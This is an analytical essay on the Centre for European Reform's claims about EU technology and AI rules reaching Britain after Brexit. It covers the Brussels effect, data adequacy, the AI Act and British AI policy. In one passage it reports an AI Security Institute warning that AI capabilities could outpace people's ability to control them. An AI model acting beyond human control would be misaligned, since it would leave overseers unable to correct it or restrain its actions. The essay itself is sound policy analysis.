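# The Centre for European Reform on UK–EU divergence in technology and AI policy after Brexit

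## The CER and its argument that EU technology rules still reach Britain

The Centre for European Reform (CER) is a London think-tank, founded in 1998, that studies the European Union and Britain's relations with it. It opened offices in Brussels in 2017 and Berlin in 2018, after Britain voted to leave the EU. In its *Mission statement*, the CER calls itself "pro-European but not uncritical" and favours the closest relationship between Britain and the EU that politics will allow. Zach Meyers, a former competition and regulatory lawyer, wrote most of its work on technology between 2021 and 2025, some of it with Camino Mortera-Martinez and John Springford. Meyers has since become director of research at the Centre on Regulation in Europe, another think-tank, and remains an associate fellow of the CER, according to his CER biography.

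Private donors supply much of the CER's money, and some of them are companies that EU technology law regulates. The Centre for European Reform's *Corporate members* lists Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft in the higher of its two membership bands, 30–50K each, and states that members respect the CER's control over its research and publications. Meyers's articles have also disclosed these ties. A note under the Centre for European Reform's *Can the UK keep up with Europe on digital competition?* (2022) names Amazon, Apple and Facebook as members and adds that the views are the author's own. These memberships are relevant where Meyers urges Brussels to apply its competition and AI laws gently, because the companies want the same thing. His main claim, that they cannot escape EU law, does not obviously benefit them.

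After Brexit, Britain kept the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, in domestic law as the UK GDPR. It wrote its own competition law for the largest online platforms, with aims similar to those of the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA). It declined to copy the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, and left AI to its existing regulators. Ministers presented this lighter approach as one of the benefits of leaving the EU. The CER argued that the benefits would be small because EU rules reach British companies and consumers anyway.

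### The argument of December 2023

The CER's case relies on the "Brussels effect", a term from Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. Bradford argues that EU rules spread abroad when companies find it simpler to follow them everywhere (the de facto effect) and when other governments copy them into law (the de jure effect). In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, the political scientist Crum (2025) highlights two of Bradford's conditions for the de facto effect. Producers must have little scope to move their business elsewhere and must find it hard to separate what they supply to the EU from what they supply to everyone else.

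Some EU laws also apply by their own terms to companies outside the EU, and Greenleaf lists this separately in *EU AI Act*. For example, a British firm that sells a recruitment tool to a German employer has to obey the AI Act because the Act covers that sale, regardless of market incentives.

Meyers set out the argument in the Centre for European Reform's *In tech, the death of the Brussels effect is greatly exaggerated*, a short online analysis published on 8 December 2023. He first argued that the most important importers set the rules of cross-border trade, and that these need not be the biggest economies, because exporters care about who buys. Europe takes about 30 per cent of the world's services imports. It was already the largest importer in 2012, and its lead has grown since.

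That total covers tourism and freight as well as software, so it is a rough guide to power over technology firms. Meyers started with it, then looked at the few American companies that the rules affect most. Meta earned 22 per cent of its revenue in Europe and Apple 24 per cent, making Europe the second-largest market for both after the United States. These figures slightly overstate the EU's share, because both companies count Britain and other non-members as part of Europe, and Apple's European segment also includes India, the Middle East and Africa.

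Meyers then argued that a technology company that leaves Europe because it dislikes the rules cannot make up the lost revenue elsewhere, as a carmaker might by shipping its cars to another country. A search engine or chatbot is usually available almost everywhere already, and an extra user costs almost nothing to serve, so leaving Europe frees up no stock to sell in other markets. Companies that threaten to leave, or to hold back new services, therefore "typically backtrack fairly quickly", he wrote.

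That leaves the option of obeying EU rules only in the EU. Meyers granted that this can be easier for software than for goods, since it doesn't require a second factory, but he thought it was often costly. When one person comments on another's post, a social network has to link both people's data, which makes it hard to treat Europeans' data differently. AI foundation models, the large models that developers use to build other products, improve with more data and more human feedback, so a model for the EU alone would be worse.

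Finally, Meyers argued that governments copy EU laws because countries with different interests and legal systems have negotiated them, and the result is often a sensible compromise based on widely shared values.

### An illustration: one model or two

In an example with invented numbers, a developer earns a profit of 100 a year from EU customers, before subtracting the 15 it spends complying with EU rules. Running a separate EU version costs another 30 for a second round of engineering and testing. Applying the EU rules everywhere avoids that 30, but may reduce the developer's profit outside the EU if customers there dislike the result.

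| EU rule | One global product | Separate EU version | Leave the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly paperwork; loses 2 elsewhere | 100 − 15 − 2 = 83 | 100 − 15 − 30 = 55 | 0 |
| Removes a popular feature; loses 50 elsewhere | 100 − 15 − 50 = 35 | 100 − 15 − 30 = 55 | 0 |
| Same, and compliance now costs 80 | 100 − 80 − 50 = −30 | 100 − 80 − 30 = −10 | 0 |

In the first row the developer applies EU rules worldwide, in the second it splits its product, and in the third it leaves Europe. The first two options both include the 100, so it does not affect the choice between them. A big European market gives the developer a reason to stay in Europe, but the choice between one product and two depends on the cost of splitting and on what customers elsewhere think of the rule. The CER's figures for imports and revenue therefore support only the half of its claim that developers will stay in Europe. The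 other half, that they will apply EU rules elsewhere, matters more for Britain, because a British customer gets those rules only if the developer chooses the single product or treats Britain as part of Europe.

A developer could also sell in Europe and ignore the rules, but it would risk large fines. Nagrath (2026) illustrates the risk in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, a critical piece for a Washington think-tank. The Act sets maximum fines as a share of worldwide turnover, up to 7 per cent for the gravest breaches and 3 per cent for providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year and expected about $13 billion a year from AI. A 3 per cent fine would be roughly $8.5 billion, or nearly two-thirds of that expected annual AI revenue.

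### When the effect fails

Meyers did not think the effect was automatic, and he blamed several of its failures on the EU. National data protection authorities were applying the GDPR in ways that made it increasingly hard to send Europeans' data abroad, which pushes companies to treat that data separately even if they protect it well elsewhere. The EU was considering limits on foreign cloud computing services. Member states were adding national requirements to EU digital laws, so a company might need different practices even within the single market.

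The other condition is that the EU's rule makes the service better for consumers, because a company that gives Europeans a better service and denies it to everyone else risks its reputation. If the rule makes the service worse, the company would risk its reputation by applying the change elsewhere, so it will keep the change inside Europe. Microsoft sold versions of Windows without its own media player or browser after EU antitrust action, but only in the EU. Google did the same with its changes to shopping results. Meta kept Threads, its rival to X, out of the EU because the coming digital competition rules might have banned the way it used data.

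Threads soon became evidence for the other side of the argument. On 13 December 2023, Meyers still described it as closed to European users in the Centre for European Reform's *Ignore the nay-sayers* (2023), a shorter version of his case. Meta opened it to them the next day. The five-month delay was not a refusal, and it fits his remark about companies that backtrack.

Meyers was responding to two newspapers. By his account, *The Economist* (a corporate member of the CER) had often suggested that EU digital laws were too onerous or too protectionist to spread, and that Europe had too few technology giants to have much influence. The *Financial Times* had pointed to the EU's shrinking share of the world economy. His point about importers is a fair reply to the *Financial Times*, at least as long as Europe keeps buying. It is a weaker reply to *The Economist*, because companies will split their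 products if a law is onerous enough, however much Europe imports, as Meyers concedes in his own list of failures.

By January 2025 the concession had become more prominent. The Centre for European Reform's *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets* (2025), which Meyers wrote for the journal *Competition Policy International*, kept the figures and the main conclusion, but its full title added that the EU would "only have itself to blame". Meyers wrote that companies threatening to withhold services had tended to backtrack "until recently", but that the number of delayed or missing services, including Apple's AI features, now seemed to be growing. He also played down the harm from such delays by remarking that Threads was struggling globally, which is hard to reconcile with the more than 300 million monthly users Meta had reported a few weeks earlier.

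Meyers described three dangers. The EU was making access to its market depend on conditions other countries would never meet, such as asking American cloud providers to prove they were immune from American law. It was passing rules that annoyed consumers. And it was legislating badly, with more than a hundred new digital laws in recent years, often passed quickly and with little thought for how they fitted together. This last criticism soon gained some support when the heads of leading European companies asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause in the AI Act, as Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) records.

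The article also gave a non-digital example from Britain. Britain had created its own product safety mark, UKCA, to replace the EU's CE mark, but had to keep accepting the CE mark for most products because many manufacturers would not pay for a second assessment just to sell in a market of Britain's size.

### Is the AI Act having this effect?

The most direct evidence comes from a Thomson Reuters Foundation survey of 2,973 companies, reported in July 2026 in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026). Of the companies that cite the AI Act in their public disclosures, 47 per cent have their headquarters outside the EU. The Foundation calls this a Brussels effect that is "not yet broad-based", which understates how limited it is. Only 13 per cent of the companies surveyed have a formal framework for governing AI, and 53 per cent of those refer to the Act, so the 47 per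 cent comes to about 96 companies, or 3 per cent of the sample. European companies from outside the EU, chiefly British, Swiss and Norwegian, make up around 24 per cent of the 96, or some two dozen firms. Many of the 96 probably sell in the EU and so fall under the Act directly, and citing the Act in a disclosure does not show that a company builds every product to its standard.

The Act's heaviest duties, which cover high-risk systems such as those used in hiring or credit, have not yet been tested. Companies had expected them to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, as the Korean journalist 송 (2026) reported in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*.

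The duties on general-purpose models are further along. Developers must, among other things, publish a summary of their training data. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) had found 39 summaries by August 2026, only one of them from a Chinese company. These summaries are an example of the first row of the table, because British readers can use a public website as easily as EU readers can, and it would make no sense to block them. The scarcity of Chinese summaries also fits the CER's reasoning, since Nagrath puts Chinese chatbots at 0.03 per cent of European chatbot traffic, which leaves their makers with little European business to lose.

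Crum doubts that the effect will be strong for AI. He argues that customers can switch models without much trouble and that providers can easily tailor applications to different countries, especially when the AI is built into a device such as a car. Meyers had said nearly the opposite about foundation models. They may both be right, because Crum is mostly describing products and Meyers the models underneath. Training a second model for Europe costs far more than switching off a feature there.

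Companies have been withholding features from European users. OpenAI at first left personalised advertising out of ChatGPT in Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads*. Apple announced in June 2026 that its rebuilt Siri assistant would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reports that there was no release date and that Apple said regulators enforcing the DMA had rejected all its proposals.

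The Siri case fits poorly with the claim that companies backtrack, because Apple still sells the phones and forgoes only whatever extra sales the assistant would have brought. Meyers's reasoning about lost revenue works best for a service sold on its own, and much AI now comes as a feature of another product. Delayed or withheld releases are still a minority, however. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports a GovAI finding that data protection rules had delayed or blocked 11 per cent of advanced model releases in Europe compared with the United States. The Siri case and the GovAI finding concern the DMA and data protection law, so they are evidence about how companies respond to EU rules in general, and only indirectly about the AI Act.

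The sceptics have so far had the stronger case on the de jure Brussels effect, because governments have copied the Act less than its supporters hoped. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the American think-tank CEPA, reports that Norway is taking the Act into its own law and Peru has passed similar laws, but Britain, Japan and Switzerland have chosen lighter approaches. South Korea borrowed the vocabulary of risk but left out the heavy checks before launch. Mok's *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* adds that many countries now want their own AI models, trained on their own languages, which gives them a reason to write their own rules. Zuleeg's *The Death of the Brussels Effect* goes much further and predicts that few will heed EU rules at all as American pressure takes over. That looks too strong when American developers are publishing documents because an EU law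 requires them.

### What the CER concluded for Britain

The EU buys more of Britain's services exports than any other market, and British exporters of information and communications technology depend on it especially heavily. Lighter rules at home therefore remove little of the regulatory burden on a British software exporter. Some of that burden comes through contracts. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a study of organisations in four African countries, distinguishes companies that the Act binds directly from those it affects indirectly, through customers' audit clauses and procurement terms or because they cannot win EU business without evidence of how they govern AI. A British supplier to a European bank is in much the same position as the second group.

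It is less clear how EU rules affect British consumers and companies that sell only in Britain, and Meyers said less about them. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that carries out tasks on websites, in Britain before the EU, according to MSPoweruser's *ChatGPT's Operator, its new AI agent, is yet to launch in Europe*. In that case, being outside the EU brought a small benefit. But Pye's *ChatGPT Health* (2026) reported that OpenAI held its health service back from both Britain and the EU. Sometimes Britain misses out on the benefits of an EU rule. After the EU made Meta open WhatsApp to rival chatbots, ChatGPT returned to it in July 2026 only in the European Economic Area, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe* (2026). Meyers had expected companies to be somewhat embarrassed about withholding such a benefit from everyone else.

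In 2023 he advised Britain to try to influence EU rules and stop seeking an advantage from lighter rules of its own. He thought the government partly agreed already, since it had scaled back its data reforms to keep data flowing from the EU and had given its competition regulator powers largely similar to the EU's. He argued that closer co-ordination, perhaps under a Labour government, would be more useful than continuing to "trumpet relatively minor regulatory divergences". He admitted that Britain had little formal say. The EU had no interest in a technology council with Britain like the one it had with the United States, and the Commission dealt with British regulators only haphazardly.

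The most practical way for Britain to influence EU technology rules appears in the 2025 article, though Meyers did not present it as advice. The AI Act leaves much of its technical detail to European standards bodies, which admit companies from outside the EU and usually decide by consensus. The British Standards Institution kept its membership of the two main bodies, CEN and CENELEC, after Brexit.

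## Data adequacy: the CER's forecast and what happened

The CER's most testable forecast was that Britain would lose its EU data adequacy decision, which lets companies send personal data there from the EU without extra safeguards. The European Commission adopted the decision in June 2021, and the CER made its forecast five months later. The decision is still in force, and the Commission has extended it to the end of 2031.

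### How adequacy works

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU, because a company could otherwise escape the rules by moving its servers. The Commission can lift the restriction for a country whose protection it finds "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a country can meet this standard by different means from the EU's, as long as they work in practice.

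The European Data Protection Board's *Draft UK adequacy decisions* (2025) sets out four steps for adopting an adequacy decision. The Commission drafts the decision, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, made up of the EU's data protection authorities) gives an opinion, member state representatives approve the draft, and the Commission adopts it. The European Parliament can scrutinise the result, as EUbusiness' *Adequacy decisions for safe data flows between EU and UK* notes, but the Commission does not have to follow its view.

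The Commission must then keep monitoring the country's law. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2574* (2025), which renewed Britain's status, if protection falls short, the Commission notifies the British government and gives it up to three months, or longer if necessary, to fix the problem. If the government doesn't fix it, the Commission starts the procedure for suspending, repealing or narrowing the decision, and in urgent cases it can act immediately. The Court of Justice can also strike a decision down. A person who objects to the transfers can complain to a national data protection authority, and a national judge can then refer the dispute to the Court.

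The EU's data adequacy decision for Britain was set to expire on 27 June 2025. The Commission said it included the expiry clause because Britain, no longer bound by EU law, would run its own data protection regime and might change it. The CER attributed the clause to "Brexit tensions".

Without adequacy, a German company that sends staff records to a British payroll firm would probably use standard contractual clauses, which are terms pre-approved by the Commission that oblige the recipient to protect the data. The sender must first assess whether the law of the receiving country undermines the clauses, and may have to add further protections, according to *EU-US data transfers under threat* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Matheson. A multinational can adopt binding corporate rules for transfers within the group, but regulators take a long time to approve them. Mondaq's *European Commission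 indicates that the UK remains adequate* points out that much of this work would fall on European companies, because they send the data.

### The forecast of November 2021

Meyers and Mortera-Martinez wrote in *The three deaths of EU-UK data adequacy* (2021) that Britain's adequacy decision would "almost certainly not endure", and that the question was "not if smooth data transfers will end, but rather when, and how".

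The CER described three ways Britain could lose its data adequacy decision. A privacy campaigner might persuade the Court of Justice that British surveillance was incompatible with EU law. Britain might change its data protection law so much that the Commission withdrew the decision. Or Britain might allow free data transfers to countries the EU did not recognise as adequate, so that Europeans' data could pass through Britain to places with weaker protection.

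They argued that avoiding all three would become politically harder over time. The government might have to restrain its intelligence agencies, disappoint influential Conservative MPs who wanted reform, and give up the data deals it had planned as part of "Global Britain". Eventually, it might prefer to let businesses bear the cost of losing adequacy.

For that cost they used the government's own estimate: £1 billion in lost trade and £420 million in compliance costs over five years. The total is £1.42 billion, or £284 million a year. Meyers and Mortera-Martinez put the annual loss at about 0.1 per cent of the value added by Britain's digitally intensive sectors. (Earlier in the same piece they give £1.4 billion as the cost of adopting standard contractual clauses. This appears to be the same total, so the two should not be added together.)

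Other estimates are higher. In an article for the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, Mariano delli Santi (*The end is nigh for US data transfers*, 2026) cites a 2020 estimate of £1 billion to £1.6 billion for legal and compliance costs alone, between two and four times the government's figure for compliance. A government determined to diverge could still have accepted these costs, which helps to explain why the CER thought one might.

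### British surveillance

The CER's legal argument about surveillance was strong. The Court of Justice had twice annulled adequacy decisions for the United States because American agencies could obtain Europeans' data from private companies. It had also repeatedly found that data collection by British agencies broke EU law. Those findings could not interrupt the flow of data while Britain was a member state, but the same practices could do so once it had left. Meyers and Mortera-Martinez thought a challenge was more likely than not to succeed.

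By December 2026 no court had struck down Britain's adequacy status, and no challenge to it had become widely known. Duball's *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (2026) describes two challenges, both concerning transfers to the United States. One is an appeal by the French MP Philippe Latombe, and the other is a complaint that Max Schrems, the Austrian campaigner behind both earlier annulments, was still drafting.

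The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 gave Britain's intelligence agencies a lighter regime for large datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. The head of an agency can authorise a whole category of such datasets at once, subject to approval by an independent judicial commissioner. The European Commission examined the new regime and accepted it, but promised to pay special attention to how it works.

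The Commission calls Britain's membership of the European Convention on Human Rights a particularly important element of its assessment. Both the Conservatives and Reform UK have promised to leave the Convention, so a change of government before 2031 could reopen the question of adequacy. The EDPB asked the Commission to monitor British orders that require companies to circumvent encryption.

An open letter from campaigners, published by Statewatch (2025), still warned of a "substantive risk" that the Court of Justice could strike down Britain's adequacy if Britain weakened its data protection law further. The CER may therefore be right about what a court would decide. But someone would first have to bring a case, and the CER, though nearly certain in 2021, gave little reason to expect one beyond remarking that it was "not unfeasible".

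### Changes to British data protection law

Meyers and Mortera-Martinez expected the Commission to tolerate small changes if relations were good. They singled out a few proposals from the government's 2021 consultation that would end adequacy regardless of politics. One would have removed the automatic right to human intervention when, for example, an algorithm alone refuses someone a mortgage. Others would have given ministers more control over the data protection regulator.

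The Conservative government abandoned the first of these in June 2022, after most respondents to its consultation opposed it. Its Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, introduced the following month, still allowed ministers to set strategic priorities for the regulator and to reject its codes of practice. The government introduced a revised version in 2023, but the bill fell when Rishi Sunak called the 2024 general election. Labour introduced a replacement without either power in October 2024, and it became the Data (Use and Access) Act on 19 June 2025.

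| What the CER called fatal in 2021 | What the 2025 Act does |
|---|---|
| People lose the automatic right to human intervention in automated decisions | They keep it, and can also contest the decision and obtain information about it |
| A minister can approve or reject the regulator's guidance | Ministers get no such veto |
| A minister appoints the regulator's chief executive | The chair and other non-executive members do so, after consulting the minister |

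The Act still loosened the rules on automated decisions. Under the GDPR, a company may not make a significant decision about someone by purely automated means unless the person consents, a contract makes it necessary or a law allows it. Britain now keeps a general ban only for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Ministers can also define what counts as "meaningful human involvement", with the approval of both Houses of Parliament.

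The Commission thought these changes would make little difference to Europeans, because a company that collects data in the EU will usually make any automated decision itself and must follow the GDPR when it does. The Commission had used the same argument in adequacy decisions for other countries. The argument would also apply to abolishing human review, which casts some doubt on the CER's claim that this reform would have been fatal to adequacy.

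The regulator's independence matters more, because EU law requires independent oversight. The Act replaced the Information Commissioner's Office with a board-led Information Commission. By October 2026, the new body was already in court against the facial recognition company Clearview AI (Crane, 2026, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*). Ministers appoint most of the non-executive members but can remove them only on specified grounds, such as serious misconduct. The regulator must now also consider innovation and competition.

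Open Rights Group (2026) argues that these duties divert the regulator from enforcing people's rights, and that its performance is already declining steeply. The Commission's figures give the critics some support. Since the 2021 decision, the regulator had handled about 40,000 complaints a year but issued only 12 fines in total. The Commission nevertheless found the regulator's powers and independence sufficient.

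The new Act received royal assent eight days before Britain's adequacy was due to expire. On 24 June 2025 the European Commission extended the old decision to 27 December, which gave it time to assess the Act. On 19 December 2025 it renewed the decision until 27 December 2031, with a review after four years (European Commission, *Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow*, 2025).

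The renewed decision covers more data than the original. In 2021 the Commission excluded data transferred for immigration control, because the Court of Appeal in London had just found that Britain's exemption for such data lacked proper safeguards. The government rewrote the exemption, lost in court again in 2023 and rewrote it once more. The Commission then removed the exclusion. In this area British law moved closer to the GDPR after Brexit because British courts required it.

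### Transfers from Britain to other countries

The CER's analysis has held up best on onward transfers. In 2021 Britain wanted to open free data flows with the United States, Australia, Singapore, Dubai and Colombia, none of which had a general adequacy decision from the EU. Meyers and Mortera-Martinez doubted this could work. If Britain exempted Europeans' data from its deals, businesses would have to separate it from British data, and the paperwork would cancel out the benefit. If Britain asked the other country for protections strong enough to satisfy Brussels, that country would have more reason to offer them to the EU directly. They thought Britain might, at best, be able to choose which countries to approach first.

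By the time of the renewal, Britain had approved new transfers only to South Korea, in 2022, and to certified American companies, in 2023. Both approvals followed EU decisions. The American one extends the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, under which American companies promise to protect Europeans' data. A company has to join the EU scheme before it can receive data under the British one.

This arrangement ties Britain to a framework that is now in doubt. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. The FTC enforces the framework, and Schrems's organisation, noyb, pointed out in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) that the EU had relied on the FTC 259 times in its decision on the framework. Schrems asked the Commission to withdraw that decision. Duball reports that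 in November 2026 EU and US officials said the ruling did not threaten the framework, although the Commission's assessment was still under way.

Delli Santi expects the British extension to fall if the EU framework does. Cañibe (2026), in *Schrems III and the UK-US Data Bridge*, disagrees. The extension rests on British regulations, which an EU court cannot annul. Since February 2026, Britain has also required other countries' data protection to be "not materially lower" than its own, a looser test than the EU's essential equivalence. Cañibe therefore thinks Britain might be able to keep allowing data transfers to America after the EU stops.

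That seems right under British law, but Britain would then be sending data freely to a large country that the EU no longer recognised as adequate, which is the situation the CER warned about. The European Commission cites inadequate safeguards on onward transfers as an example of what would trigger its three-month procedure.

Cañibe takes some comfort from the Commission's decision to renew adequacy despite the EDPB's complaint that Britain's new test does not refer to independent oversight, redress or government access to data. However, the Commission did not accept that those subjects were missing altogether. It noted that the Act requires ministers to consider a foreign regulator's powers and the available forms of redress, and recorded a British assurance that they would also consider government access. A British decision to keep data transfers to America going would test that assurance.

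### British ideas in the EU's own proposals

Meyers and Mortera-Martinez also predicted that the EU would adopt some of Britain's milder ideas. Their example was cookies, the small files that websites store on people's devices. Britain wanted to drop the consent requirement for harmless cookies, such as those that only count visitors, and to let people accept or refuse tracking once instead of on every site. The 2025 Act made the first of these changes.

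In November 2025 the Commission proposed similar rules in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Websites would be able to measure their own audiences without consent, but would have to respect the preferences users set in their browsers. The package would also make it easier for companies to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract. The law firm Lewis Silkin wrote in *EU Santa delivers expected, but still welcome, gift of adequacy this Christmas* (2025) that the proposals seemed to be inspired by Britain's reforms.

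The CER was right about the direction of EU policy, at least as far as the Commission is concerned, but less accurate about how the change would come. It expected a revision of the EU's separate ePrivacy law, which the Commission gave up on in 2025, and expected browsers to phase out tracking cookies, which Google decided not to do in Chrome. British influence is also hard to prove, because the French regulator already allowed some harmless cookies without consent in 2021, as Meyers and Mortera-Martinez themselves noted.

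### Was the forecast wrong?

The forecast that adequacy would "almost certainly not endure" was wrong. It had no deadline, so a later collapse could still seem to vindicate it, but the 2025 expiry date was a fair test. By then Lewis Silkin was describing the renewal as expected.

A more generous reading is that Britain kept adequacy because it gave up the reforms the CER had warned about. The UEA Law School similarly interprets the renewal as a judgment that continuity and trust mattered more than short-term divergence. The generous reading fits what happened with onward transfers and the regulator's independence. It fits automated decisions less well, because adequacy was only one reason to drop the plan to end human review, which was also unpopular at home. It does not fit surveillance, where Britain gave its agencies more freedom and still kept adequacy.

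The forecast was wrong on this reading too. Meyers and Mortera-Martinez knew that Britain could keep adequacy by compromising, but they predicted that it would not, because the compromises would become "harder for the UK to swallow". That judgment about British politics began to prove wrong under the Conservatives, two years before Labour took office and sought a wider reset with the EU. Their judgment of what Brussels would tolerate looks better, though Britain never enacted the reforms that would have tested it.

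## AI law: the white paper, Bletchley and the CER's advice to Labour

Britain inherited no AI law from the EU, because the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, after Britain had left. British ministers could therefore choose whether to write an AI law at all, whereas with data protection they had to decide how much of an existing EU law to change. This makes AI the hardest test of the CER's claim that Britain gains little by diverging from EU rules.

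### Principles in Britain, duties in the EU

In its AI white paper of March 2023, the Conservative government asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection, to apply five principles to AI in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way for people to challenge decisions. The principles had no legal force. Ministers said they might later require regulators to take the principles into account, but they had not done so when the Conservatives lost the 2024 election.

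The AI Act imposes duties directly on companies. It bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets detailed requirements for high-risk uses. Developers of general-purpose models face separate rules. They must all document how they built their models, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

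Using software to rank job applicants is one of the high-risk uses. Before selling such software in the EU, its maker will have to assess the risks, check the training data for bias and make sure that a person can oversee the results. An employer that uses it will have to tell applicants. In Britain, neither the maker nor the employer has duties specific to AI. An applicant who suspects discrimination can sue under equality law or complain to the data protection regulator, as they could before the white paper.

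This contrast is still mostly theoretical, because the EU's postponed high-risk duties will not start before December 2027. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, so that is where the two systems currently differ most.

Neil Ross, a consultant at Public First, sees the EU's changes to its AI Act as a point in Britain's favour. In his chapter of UK in Changing Europe's *UK-EU alignment and divergence* (2026), he recalls that EU legislators had to rewrite much of the draft in 2023 because they had not foreseen generative AI, and that Brussels moved to lighten the burden on companies in 2025. British ministers had worried about this very problem of legislating for a fast-changing technology.

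The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls existing British law "patchy and confused" and points out that no single body co-ordinates AI regulation. Its examples include software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without good reason. The committee, made up of MPs and peers, fears that some people harmed by AI will be unable to get redress.

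### The CER's 2023 brief and the Bletchley summit

In the CER's September 2023 policy brief, *How Europe can make the most of AI*, Meyers and Springford (2023) wanted EU businesses to adopt AI faster, and did not discuss the white paper. They used Britain mainly as a warning, saying that it was strong in basic research but that its productivity had stalled because businesses had failed to invest in existing technology. They were more complimentary about the CMA, Britain's competition regulator, and presented its forthcoming study of AI models as a way for regulators to learn about the technology.

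Some of their advice still resembled the white paper. They wanted regulators to explain how existing laws applied to AI, and thought this guidance would often be enough without new legislation. But they thought voluntary promises favoured large companies with established reputations, and that binding rules would help smaller ones earn the same trust. They considered the draft AI Act a reasonable basis for such rules, but worried it placed most of the responsibility on businesses that use AI, which may be unable to inspect the code or training data of the models they buy. The Joint Committee made a similar complaint about British law three years later.

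Meyers and Springford dismissed the Commission president's talk of extinction as unwarranted alarm about a technology that was "currently no more than an advanced form of autocomplete", a passage that has aged badly. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, warned the prime minister that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records that Burnham read the warning to MPs. The autocomplete remark was an aside in a brief about economics, but it helps to explain why the CER initially treated AI regulation as a question of trust and business adoption.

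Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, took the dangers more seriously. In November 2023 he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, that developers had a particular responsibility for safety, and that governments should study the risks together. Each country remained free to choose its own rules. A smaller group of governments and leading developers also agreed to co-operate on testing new models before release, and Sunak launched AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, to carry out Britain's tests.

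Meyers (2024), in *In the UK's plans for AI, Brussels still looms large*, cited four sources of shared principles: the Bletchley summit, a G7 process begun in Hiroshima, the EU–US Trade and Technology Council and an executive order by President Biden. He wrote that many countries agreed that developers of powerful models should be open about how the models work and take steps to make them safe. In his view, the AI Act simply made these obligations more concrete.

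That describes the aims fairly, but the Bletchley governments had not agreed to turn them into law. The consensus also proved fragile. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in July Meyers was discussing what might replace the Trade and Technology Council.

### Which companies Britain should regulate

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the "handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Meyers published his advice three weeks later. He supported the plan, partly because several developers had not kept to the voluntary arrangements made under Sunak. He urged Labour to leave out companies that only build or use AI applications.

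Meyers's reasons for leaving them out fit poorly with the CER's wider argument, because he was conceding that Britain could benefit from diverging from a large part of the AI Act. He wrote that there was little international agreement about which uses of AI were risky, and that companies could adapt those uses to each country, as Apple had done by delaying AI features in the EU. The EU's rules on uses would therefore have less influence abroad than its rules on models. If Britain relied on its existing laws on employment, equality and cybersecurity, it might become a more attractive place to try out new products.

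He expected the Brussels effect to work for the models themselves, and acknowledged that this "raises a question about whether UK rules are necessary at all". His only answer was that a compatible British law would do little extra harm, even if the EU's rules turned out to be bad for innovation. This eases worries about a British law but is a weak reason to want one. A better reason is that British authorities cannot enforce the AI Act or demand information under it. If a model caused harm in Britain, they would depend on Brussels or the developer's goodwill.

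### A higher and clearer threshold

Meyers wanted Britain to regulate fewer models than the EU and to say more clearly which ones. Under the AI Act, a model falls into the strictest category if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act presumes it does if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers can contest that presumption. The Commission can also put a smaller model in the category after considering, among other things, how many people use it. Meyers thought this discretion created uncertainty, and that the EU's thresholds might catch many existing models.

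A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes roughly six operations multiplied by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. To illustrate the difference, the table applies this rule to three invented models and supposes that Britain had set a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above a British 10^26? |
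|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The higher threshold affects only the 400-billion-parameter model. If its developer also sells it in the EU, the developer has to meet the EU's duties anyway and avoids only a second regulator. If the developer sells it only in Britain, it escapes these duties altogether. But by Meyers's own reasoning, few developers would give up the European market, so the higher threshold would reduce their regulatory burden only slightly.

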